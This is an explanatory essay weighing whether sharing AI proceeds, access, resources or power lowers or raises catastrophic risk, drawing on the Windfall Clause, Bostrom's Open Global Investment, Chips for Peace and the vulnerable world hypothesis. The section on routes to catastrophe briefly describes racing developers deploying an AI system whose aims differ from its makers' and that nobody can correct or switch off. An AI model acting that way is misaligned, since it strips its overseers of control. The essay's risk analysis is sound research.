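# Does Broad Sharing of AI Gains Reduce or Raise Catastrophic Risk?

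## What can be shared, and which catastrophes are at stake

Sharing AI gains, often called benefit sharing, means deliberately giving people or states other than AI's developers part of what AI produces, beyond what markets already spread. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed sharing cash, company shares, access to AI models, and chips and know-how. Many of them argue from fairness or economic development. Some researchers also argue from safety, holding that wide sharing makes an AI catastrophe less likely because rivals who expect a share of the gains have less reason to race each other. Others expect the reverse, because some kinds of sharing give dangerous capabilities to more people or states. A third group thinks that spreading the technology itself protects societies, since nobody then holds it alone. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting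 loss of human control over AI systems, or irreversible rule by a few people.

Three American companies make the most capable AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year that month (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026), and Anthropic's had reportedly reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by the end of July (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). By default much of this income goes to the suppliers of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, and the rest belongs to shareholders. Some suppliers are also shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026),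 which covers the company's November stock market listing, reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and that its suppliers Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock.

### Proceeds, access and resources

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts proposals by the stage of production at which sharing happens: the resources used to build AI, access to the finished systems, or the proceeds from selling them. The paper covers sharing between countries, but the same categories fit sharing within one.

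Sharing proceeds means passing on money or ownership through cash payments, taxes, dividends or company shares. Its main advantage is that recipients can spend money on whatever they need, including things unrelated to AI. In one recent example of such sharing, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, and allows the board to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November listing, 5% is worth about $75 billion. ABC News's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the total for the "public good" at roughly 20% of its shares, counting pledges by founders and employees.

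The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Other proposals, such as the Windfall Clause, would have companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits.

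Sharing access means letting others use AI systems through an application such as a chatbot, through a developer interface that lets their own software send requests to the model, or by downloading the model itself. A model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify has open weights. Amazon shares its Ergo model this way, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found it 177 days behind the best closed models in early December. The channel matters a great deal for safety, because a company that serves a model through its own interface can watch for abuse, add safeguards and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

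The third category, sharing resources, covers the chips, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods that a developer needs to build AI. Dennis and colleagues cite an innovation laboratory in Nairobi, which Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced in 2024 as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. The laboratory is meant to support local organisations developing AI services. Giving one resource without the others may achieve little. For example, a country without engineers cannot do much with donated chips.

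Projects often fall into more than one category. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, the training data and the code. The weights give others access to the model, and the data and code help them build their own.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety" and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. That may be a sensible policy goal, but it is less useful as a definition for judging risk. A transfer that spread a dangerous capability would not count as benefit sharing, so the definition would partly settle whether sharing can be dangerous before anyone looked at the evidence.

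### Benefits and power

None of the three categories guarantees the recipient any influence over the technology. Power sharing means giving others a say in how AI is developed and used, such as a vote on whether to release a new model or a veto over its military use.

Anthropic's share structure shows that a company can share profits without sharing control. As Zinner describes, Amazon and Google hold a class of stock with the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold a single share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Anthropic set up the Public Benefit Fund as a wholly owned company, so whoever eventually receives the fund's money gains no say in how Anthropic is run.

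The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power is less clear when the transfer is large or permanent. A government that receives a very large, irrevocable payment can use it to buy chips, weapons or allies. A government that receives the weights of a leading model has gained power, even if the parties call the transfer something else. Transfers that the giver can revoke may instead increase the giver's power. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries may come to rely on foreign AI for critical functions, and that the states controlling it could then extract concessions, much as states that control oil do today.

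### Four routes to catastrophe

Competition can lead developers to build AI carelessly. Suppose two developers are close to building a system far more capable than any before it, and testing it properly would take six months. Each knows that the other may release first and capture the market or, if the developers are states, gain a military advantage. Race pressure is this incentive to cut safety work to reach a capability before a rival. If both cut safety work, one of them may deploy a system whose aims differ from what its makers intended and that nobody can correct or switch off. This can happen even if neither developer wants it or is unusually reckless.

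Misuse, by contrast, requires someone who intends harm. A terrorist group might use an AI system to help design a biological weapon, or a government might use one to attack another country's power grid. The number of people with access matters directly, since one such user among many millions could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The damage could also occur far from where the sharing took place, and Dennis and colleagues expect poorer countries to suffer more because they have fewer means to respond.

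AI could also cause a war between states even if it works exactly as its makers intended. A government that believes a rival will soon have AI that confers a permanent military lead may prefer to bomb the rival's data centres, or start a wider war, while it still has a chance of winning. It would be acting out of fear of what the rival will do with that lead, and it could have this fear even if the rival has no hostile plans.

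The last route is a seizure of lasting power by a few people, such as company leaders, a head of government or a group of military officers. Rulers have generally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who have sometimes refused it. AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of that check. AI surveillance would also make it harder for opponents to organise, and such a regime might last indefinitely.

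### Why the question has no single answer

The table below shows how sharing each of the four things might lower or raise the risk of catastrophe by each of the four routes. Every entry is a claim from the debate that still needs testing.

| What is shared | Loss of control through careless racing | Deliberate misuse | War between states | Seizure of lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | Lowers: losing the race costs less | Little direct effect | Lowers: a rival's success is less threatening | Disputed: recipients gain means of their own, or come to depend on the payer |
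| Access | Disputed: less need to build a rival system, or an easier path to catching up | Disputed: attackers gain tools, and so do defenders | Disputed: reassures rivals, or upsets the military balance | Lowers if users hold the weights; raises if the provider can cut them off |
| Resources | Raises: more developers compete at the frontier | Raises: more actors can build dangerous systems | Disputed: a narrower gap may calm rivals or alarm them | Lowers: more countries can build their own AI |
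| Power | Lowers: others can insist on caution | No settled claim | Lowers: rivals can check what the leader does | Lowers: more people can say no |

The access row implies that someone chiefly worried about a seizure of power has a reason to welcome the release of a powerful model with open weights, while someone chiefly worried about biological weapons has a reason to oppose it. Both could be right about the risk that worries them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued along the lines of the first view in June 2026, calling for AI to be distributed broadly instead of left to a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He published the argument alongside news of OpenAI's planned share sale, so it also served the company's interests.

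The effects within a single entry can also conflict. Dennis and colleagues describe two effects of sharing on a race between the state or developer that is ahead (the leader) and the one behind (the laggard). A credible promise of a share makes losing less bad, so the laggard may decide to invest less and safely collect its share. But if the leader shares technology, the laggard's chance of winning goes up, and it may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Which effect is larger depends on what the leader shares. Even people who agreed on the direction of every entry might disagree about the total, because they would still have to judge how likely each route is.

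### Within a country and between countries

Who receives the share also matters. Within one country, sharing is mostly between the owners of AI companies and people who work for a living. If AI replaces much human labour, income will shift from wages to owners, and a government can respond with taxes and payments that its own courts enforce. Such measures might affect whether citizens tolerate AI and the rules that govern it, and whether a small group of owners comes to dominate politics.

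No court can enforce the bargain between countries, and their record of voluntary generosity is poor. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. But the rivalries that could produce an arms race or a war are largely between states. Paying every American a dividend from AI profits would do nothing to reassure the Chinese government about losing the AI race, and might even make Americans keener to win it.

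A single project can also have opposite effects at the two levels. Giving chips to an authoritarian government narrows the gap in power between that country and the leading ones, but it may widen the gap between the government and its citizens. Shared access may likewise fail to reach people outside the cities. In one study of sub-Saharan Africa that Dennis and colleagues cite, 47% of city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12% of people in the countryside.

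### What markets would spread anyway

All of these effects need to be compared with what would have happened without deliberate sharing. The first challenge Dennis and colleagues raise is that a sharing programme could be redundant. If companies compete for customers everywhere and prices keep falling, the benefits of AI may reach most people anyway. They already had evidence for this in early 2025, when people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama models hundreds of millions of times.

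Since then, evidence on access has mostly strengthened the objection. Raschka puts the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a typical lag of about four months. Dangerous skills reach open models somewhat later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The lags differ partly because the measures test different things, but all of them are short. A programme that gave a poor country free access to a leading model might therefore provide capabilities only some months before the country could download them. The same reasoning applies to harm. If attackers will have a hacking tool by summer anyway, releasing it in spring adds a few months of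 danger, which could still be serious if defenders needed those months to repair their software.

Many people cannot use a model even if anyone may download it. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In early 2025, a moderate month's use of a leading model through its developer interface cost about $18. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so those percentages are probably out of date, but the lack of cables and electricity will take longer to fix.

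The objection is weaker for resources. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and the United States restricts their export, so a government that donated them would often give recipients something they could not have bought. The objection is weakest for proceeds, because competition can make AI cheap to use without giving anyone outside an AI company a claim on its profits. Members of the public could buy Anthropic shares in November, but only if they had savings to spend.

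The baseline can also change. Companies release open weights because it currently suits them, and governments could stop them. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If it had passed one, markets would be spreading AI less widely, and any deliberate programme of sharing access would have a larger effect, good or bad.

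## The view that sharing lowers catastrophic risk

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that fairness entitles everyone to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to make it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If someone builds AI far more capable than people, she will bear part of the risk, so they think she should also get part of the benefit. These fairness arguments would hold even if sharing did nothing for safety. Whether sharing makes catastrophe less likely depends on how rivals, governments and citizens would behave if they expected to gain.

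### Losing the race would cost less

One argument for a safety benefit concerns race pressure. It has four premises:

1. Developers and states cut safety work because they expect second place to cost them a great deal.
2. A share of the winner's gains would make up for much of that cost.
3. They can rely on receiving the share.
4. Those with less to lose will take fewer risks in order to win.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the idea to AI developers, who face a collective action problem because all of them might prefer a careful industry, but none wants to be careful alone. Agreements to distribute the economic gains from winning the race could ease that problem. Dennis and colleagues extend the reasoning to states and the danger of war. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it could share some benefits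 with competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive.

The argument depends most on the second premise. A company that loses the race mostly loses money, and a share of the winner's profits could replace much of it. A government may be more afraid of a rival's permanent military lead, which no share of profits would offset. Justen (2024) accepts this point in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. He thinks the United States might have to share power as well as benefits to persuade China to stop its most advanced AI development, for example by handing over the weights of leading models or granting a veto over their use. Otherwise, China could fear that the Americans would break the deal and keep the technology for themselves.

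The third premise also worries people who favour sharing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists benefit sharing as one way to make a national AI project less focused on racing, but it suggests only "soft commitments" because binding ones are probably not technically feasible. Some formal models of races find exceptions to the fourth premise.

### Open Global Investment

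The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that rivals buy their share of AI's gains in advance. In the main example in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), a single American company leads the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and lists its shares on a stock exchange. People, pension funds and governments anywhere can buy them, including strategic rivals of the United States, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

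All the shares pay out profits, but they carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. The company could reserve the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, which would reward those countries for accepting safety rules. The American government would still regulate the company and could halt work on more advanced models until it met safety standards.

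Shares would do little to reassure foreign investors if the US government could seize them. An AGI company might earn enormous profits, put many people out of work and matter greatly to national security, all of which would tempt a government to nationalise it. Bostrom therefore wants American leaders to promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares, and ideally to write these promises into laws and treaties.

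The company could also put data centres and intellectual property in several countries, so that no one government could take everything. Bostrom suggests a safeguard in which a group of countries each hold a cryptographic key. The American data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages, so a large majority could shut the data centres down if the United States broke its word. He also expects self-interest to provide some protection, because politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would lose money if the government confiscated the company.

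He argues that a government that owns part of the leading company and has some say in what it builds has less reason to race against it or sabotage it than a government with no stake. If AGI came from a secret American state project, or from a private company closed to outside investors, he thinks rivals would have stronger reasons to build their own.

Bostrom does not expect a large effect under present conditions. He writes that this degree of participation is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might reduce their urgency or scale. The United States might also refuse to export its most capable systems, in which case foreign shareholders would receive dividends but not the technology. He can imagine rivals stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of human extinction, though much of their restraint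 would then come from the danger itself.

In the one-company version, race pressure would also fall partly for reasons that have little to do with sharing. Governments would subsidise the chosen company, restrict competitors' access to advanced chips and let it buy up other developers. A large lead would give the company time for safety work, whoever owned its shares. Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation, and doesn't favour either version.

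Anthropic and OpenAI were both private companies when he wrote the paper in June 2025. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which moved the industry closer to his model of ownership. But Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders have little say.

### Those who gain will accept limits

Sharing might also lower risk by winning consent to safety rules. This argument runs as follows:

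1. Keeping catastrophic risk low requires rules that most governments and publics obey.
2. The rules impose costs, such as giving up a domestic AI industry or waiting longer for new products.
3. Governments and publics will accept the rules if they receive benefits worth more than those costs.
4. Once they have accepted, the prospect of losing the benefits will stop them from breaking the rules.

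Dennis and colleagues point out that countries with less advanced AI sectors may stay out of a safety agreement for fear of holding back their own industries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, therefore treats distributing AI resources and technology as a way to persuade states that are not at the frontier to join.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty under which many states would join a moratorium while a small, vetted group did the most advanced research. The consortium's governance would include benefit sharing so that outsiders see the project as an effort on behalf of humanity. The aim is legitimacy, the belief that a rule deserves to be followed, which matters because most members would give up research that a few others continued.

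O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) make a domestic version of the argument in *The Windfall Clause*. They expect people to be less likely to support a drastic and destabilising response to AI if payments from AI profits maintain their living standards. They would also rather settle how the gains are divided before anyone has become extremely rich, when they expect negotiations to be calmer. This supports a claim about stability better than one about safety, because a public that feels secure might accept strict rules for AI companies but might also stop asking for them.

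The argument depends most on its third premise, and the trade-off differs greatly between countries. China would give up a great deal by promising not to build frontier models. A state with no prospect of building them would give up little, and cheap access to someone else's could easily be worth more.

### Benefits in return for safety commitments

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) turns this argument into a proposed international agreement. Its title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Cullen O'Keefe, who was also lead author on the Windfall Clause report, proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states willing to make three commitments.

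Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard, which would probably include testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members. They would also work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members through security rules for model weights and export controls on chips.

Each commitment supports the others. Benefit sharing compensates members for the burden of regulation, and export controls prevent outsiders from undercutting those who comply. Recipients would help design the scheme from the start. They could choose among cash, subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, and support for building their own expertise.

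Inspectors from a central organisation and experts from other member states would check that each country followed the rules. A country that broke them could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. In 2024 O'Keefe thought this threat was strong because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The threat of losing access to models is weaker because anyone can now download models only a few months behind the best.

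O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could make things worse. The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members, but a state that could leave with donated chips or model weights would undermine the agreement. He also says that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may go easy on their own leading companies for national security reasons. An independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China joined.

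Justen develops the same idea from the point of view of American strategy and calls it strategic benefit sharing. His precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States gave Western Europe money and modern technology after the Second World War and gained stronger allies, larger markets and a more stable region. Justen thinks something similar in AI could attract states into a coalition like O'Keefe's. It could also protect an American lead, which would let the leading project slow down and do more safety work.

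For the second purpose, the United States might give a competitor specialised AI systems mainly useful for defence, in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights. Allies that supply important parts of the chip industry, such as Taiwan, might receive military protection and money in exchange for secure supplies and stronger export controls.

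Justen would control risk by limiting which models the United States shares and how. It could offer narrow models for tasks such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations behind its best. It could also serve them through a developer interface, which would let it limit the speed and number of copies and cut off a government that broke its promises. These controls make the benefit conditional, but they also give the recipient reason to doubt that it will last. Justen calls credibility a key challenge for any such deal.

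Some of the risks Justen lists would come from the payments themselves. A state that expects a reward for slowing down might speed up first to strengthen its bargaining position. A very generous offer might convince other governments that AI will decide who dominates the world, and states left out could feel cheated. Protecting an American lead could also backfire if the Americans used it to build new models faster than they could make them safe. Justen thinks good policy design can manage these dangers, and that they justify vigilance rather than giving up on sharing.

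### No small group could rule the rest

The third argument concerns a seizure of lasting power. Its premises are:

1. Advanced AI could direct a very large part of the world's income to the owners of a few companies.
2. People with that much wealth could dominate politics, perhaps for a very long time.
3. If the gains were widely spread, other people and institutions would have enough resources of their own to resist.

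O'Keefe and colleagues support the first two steps. They foresee income shifting from workers to owners, and think a few firms may come to dominate the industry because large developers have cost advantages over small ones. Shareholders could then have disproportionate sway over society for as long as that dominance lasted. Bostrom and colleagues worry about regimes kept in place by automated security. They also suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than accept a 10% chance of power over ten people and a 90% chance of none. If so, most people would favour keeping power widely spread.

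Bostrom argues that open shareholding would spread ownership more widely than an American state project. He estimates that stock ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and a value close to 1 means one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. Both figures are extremely high, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders. He puts more trust in the division of power between a company and its government, since each could obstruct the other.

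The third premise is the critical one. Money can pay for lawyers, newspapers, political campaigns and, for states, armies. But whoever controls the AI systems may still be able to overpower people who only receive income from them, particularly if those people also depend on the systems for security.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is meant to secure a wide distribution of AI gains before anyone knows which company will win. A company that signs legally commits to donating part of its profits if its annual pre-tax profit becomes extremely large relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Because the threshold rises with world output, the clause would still apply only to exceptional profits even if the whole economy grew quickly.

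O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative set of rates. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so earning more never leaves a company with less. In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates | Profit in this bracket in the example | Donation |
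|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion that year, just under 10% of its profit. The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. Its small early payments would give the organisation that distributes the money time to set itself up, and would make it harder for the company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

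O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket, and today's AI companies are far below it. Even at the 2017 level of world output, about $81 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $81 billion of profit, which is more than Anthropic's yearly revenue in the summer of 2026.

American directors must act in their company's interests, but this does not necessarily rule out a promise to make windfall payments. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts generally defer to directors' business judgement but require donations to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the tax deduction limit for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

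O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge pay in stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant looks absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable at the time.

To estimate that expected cost, they suppose a company has a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the example and would then pay the same amount every year forever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise would cost about $649 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, they argue, the company would gain goodwill, recruit more easily, and face less risk that a government would seize its assets.

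This reasoning works best for companies that are unlikely ever to have to pay. Signing costs a company more as its chance of a windfall rises, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues regard the project as urgent. AI companies' prospects have improved greatly since 2020, so the same promise would probably look more expensive to them now.

The Windfall Clause report is "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause. Investors might prefer companies that had not signed, which would help less public-spirited developers win the AI race. To reduce this problem, a company could promise non-voting shares instead of cash. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also relies on shares. A company large enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to evade the law.

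The clause also leaves control of the technology in private hands, as O'Keefe and colleagues admit. It would therefore limit inequality of income more than inequality of power, although they think it would mildly reduce a successful company's power by taking some of its money.

### Why vast gains could make sharing cheap

All these proposals require someone to give up money or technology, but Bostrom and colleagues argue that the sacrifice could become very small. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. That would require world output to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, so six doublings at that pace would take more than two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up growth greatly,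 and they cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy could then double every year or even every month.

An extremely rich state might be able to give everyone in the world a good life with 0.1% of its output. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything at all. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that policy should focus on guaranteeing a small amount of generosity, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity" after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

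If they are right, the first two arguments become easier to put into practice. A leader could offer a rival or a reluctant government an enormous improvement in living standards at almost no cost to itself. But such an offer cannot satisfy a desire to be richer or stronger than others, because one side's gain in rank is the other's loss. Bostrom makes this point in his 2025 paper and adds that promises of astronomical wealth may seem too unreal to calm anyone during the race. He thinks ordinary shares might reassure people more, because they can watch the value rise.

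The prospect of vast gains gives less support to the third argument. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a generous future could come about because many actors each have some influence over it, or because one extremely powerful actor happens to be slightly generous. In the second case, everyone might be rich, but they would have no protection if that actor stopped being generous.

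## The view that sharing raises catastrophic risk

Even if sharing gave people better reasons to be careful, it could give more of them the means to cause a catastrophe. People who fear this worry most about shared models, chips and know-how, which recipients could use to do harm directly. They have less reason to object to shared money, although it could also raise the risk.

### If mass harm became easy

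Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's scenario, physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal. Very few people would want to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion or just to see what would happen, but in a population of billions there would probably be hundreds of them.

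The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing their citizens and cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

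The danger depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much harm a single use can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. An AI model that could guide an untrained team through that work would let many more people attempt it, so safety would depend heavily on how many people could use the model without supervision.

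Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, and he warned that extreme cases make bad policy. The lack of a trend is a fair reason to doubt that the danger was close when he wrote. It is less reassuring about a new capability such as Bostrom's pathogen, which might do most of its damage before anyone collected much data.

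If such a capability did spread, Bostrom thinks intensive surveillance might be the only general protection left. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A government that ran such a system would be very hard to remove. Open release, which some people favour as a protection against tyranny, might therefore lead to it.

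The hypothesis is compatible with many ways of sharing benefits. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, so customers would not need their own machines. An AI company that serves its model through its own interface works in a similar way, as long as its safeguards hold.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or by accident. If the holders are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^(N × T), where N is the number of holders and T is the number of years. Over ten years, the risk is about 10% with one holder, 40% with five and more than 99% with fifty.

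Independence means that knowing whether one holder fails doesn't help predict whether another will. In practice it would help, partly because the holders might all use the same model. If that model had a hidden flaw, they might all fail together, and if the model turned out to be harmless, none of them would. The table compares three cases, each with an average risk per holder of 1% a year.

| Number of holders | Holders are independent | Even odds that the yearly risk is 0% or 2% for every holder | All holders fail together or not at all |
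|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

In this table, adding holders never reduces the risk of disaster, but the near certainty of disaster with fifty holders depends on assuming that each holder's risk is known and independent of the others'.

Nuclear history is another reason to be careful with the 1% figure. Five states have had nuclear weapons since 1964. If each had run an independent 1% annual risk of launching a nuclear attack, the chance of no attack by 2018 would have been only about 7%. Yet nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to Bostrom, some scholars credit luck. But these states also had strong reasons not to attack each other, and those reasons would not deter someone willing to die.

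Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that small changes in the number of holders may matter less than the simple formula implies. He estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, and halving the number covers only a small part of that range. By the same logic, doubling the number of vetted laboratories with access to a dangerous model might add little risk, while expanding access from a hundred laboratories to a hundred million members of the public would add a great deal.

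Restricting access may be most useful when a dangerous technology first appears, because it may then require special equipment and skills. Bostrom thinks screening the few people who have them could reduce the risk for several years. Governments could use that time to prepare for wider use.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Having more holders of a powerful AI model can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. If ten laboratories have the same model and nine conclude that releasing its weights would do more harm than good, the tenth can still disagree and publish them, and the others cannot undo it. The laboratory most optimistic about release therefore decides for all ten, and it is the one most likely to have judged release too favourably.

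*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names this problem and models it mathematically. In the model, each actor estimates an action's value to the common good, with some random error. If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

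One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, but in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that the problem does not affect every group of actors, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this would help. In one version of their model, an actor with three equally well-informed peers should go ahead only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than harmless. But the actor has to recognise the situation and know roughly how many others are in it. AI developers could probably do both, though a company that expects to profit from a release has a motive to ignore the result.

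*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues largely concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have deferred too much to authority. A good average record is also less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible.

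They prefer remedies such as majority votes among those able to act and temporary agreements to hold back. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year. A small field can do this more easily than a large one, so spreading the ability to build advanced AI would make such an agreement harder to reach.

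The same mathematics applies in reverse to vetoes. If ten governments could each block the release of a new model, the most pessimistic one would decide whether it came out, and some safe and useful models would probably never appear. People who fear catastrophe above all might accept that drawback of sharing power. But a single government could also veto a safety measure.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

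In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy of nonproliferation for advanced AI. They expect the great powers to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. But they think that all states, including rivals, have an interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. They recommend three kinds of control, based on those for weapons of mass destruction:

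- **Compute security:** Governments would monitor shipments of advanced chips, keep track of where the chips are and stop smuggling. Chips could also contain features that report their location.
- **Information security:** Developers and governments would protect the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- **AI security:** Companies would build safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers can screen orders for known pathogens.

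Under this approach, giving chips to a country that could not guard them would be a mistake. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model would be worse, since anyone could copy them and remove the safeguards. Companies could still offer access through their own interfaces, and cash payments could continue.

In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that once a dangerous technology has spread, destroying existing capabilities and preventing people from using what they know may be much harder than stopping the spread would have been. He favors letting a few actors develop and even stockpile autonomous weapons. These actors would then want to police everyone else to preserve their special status. Countries that gave up the technology could receive security guarantees in return.

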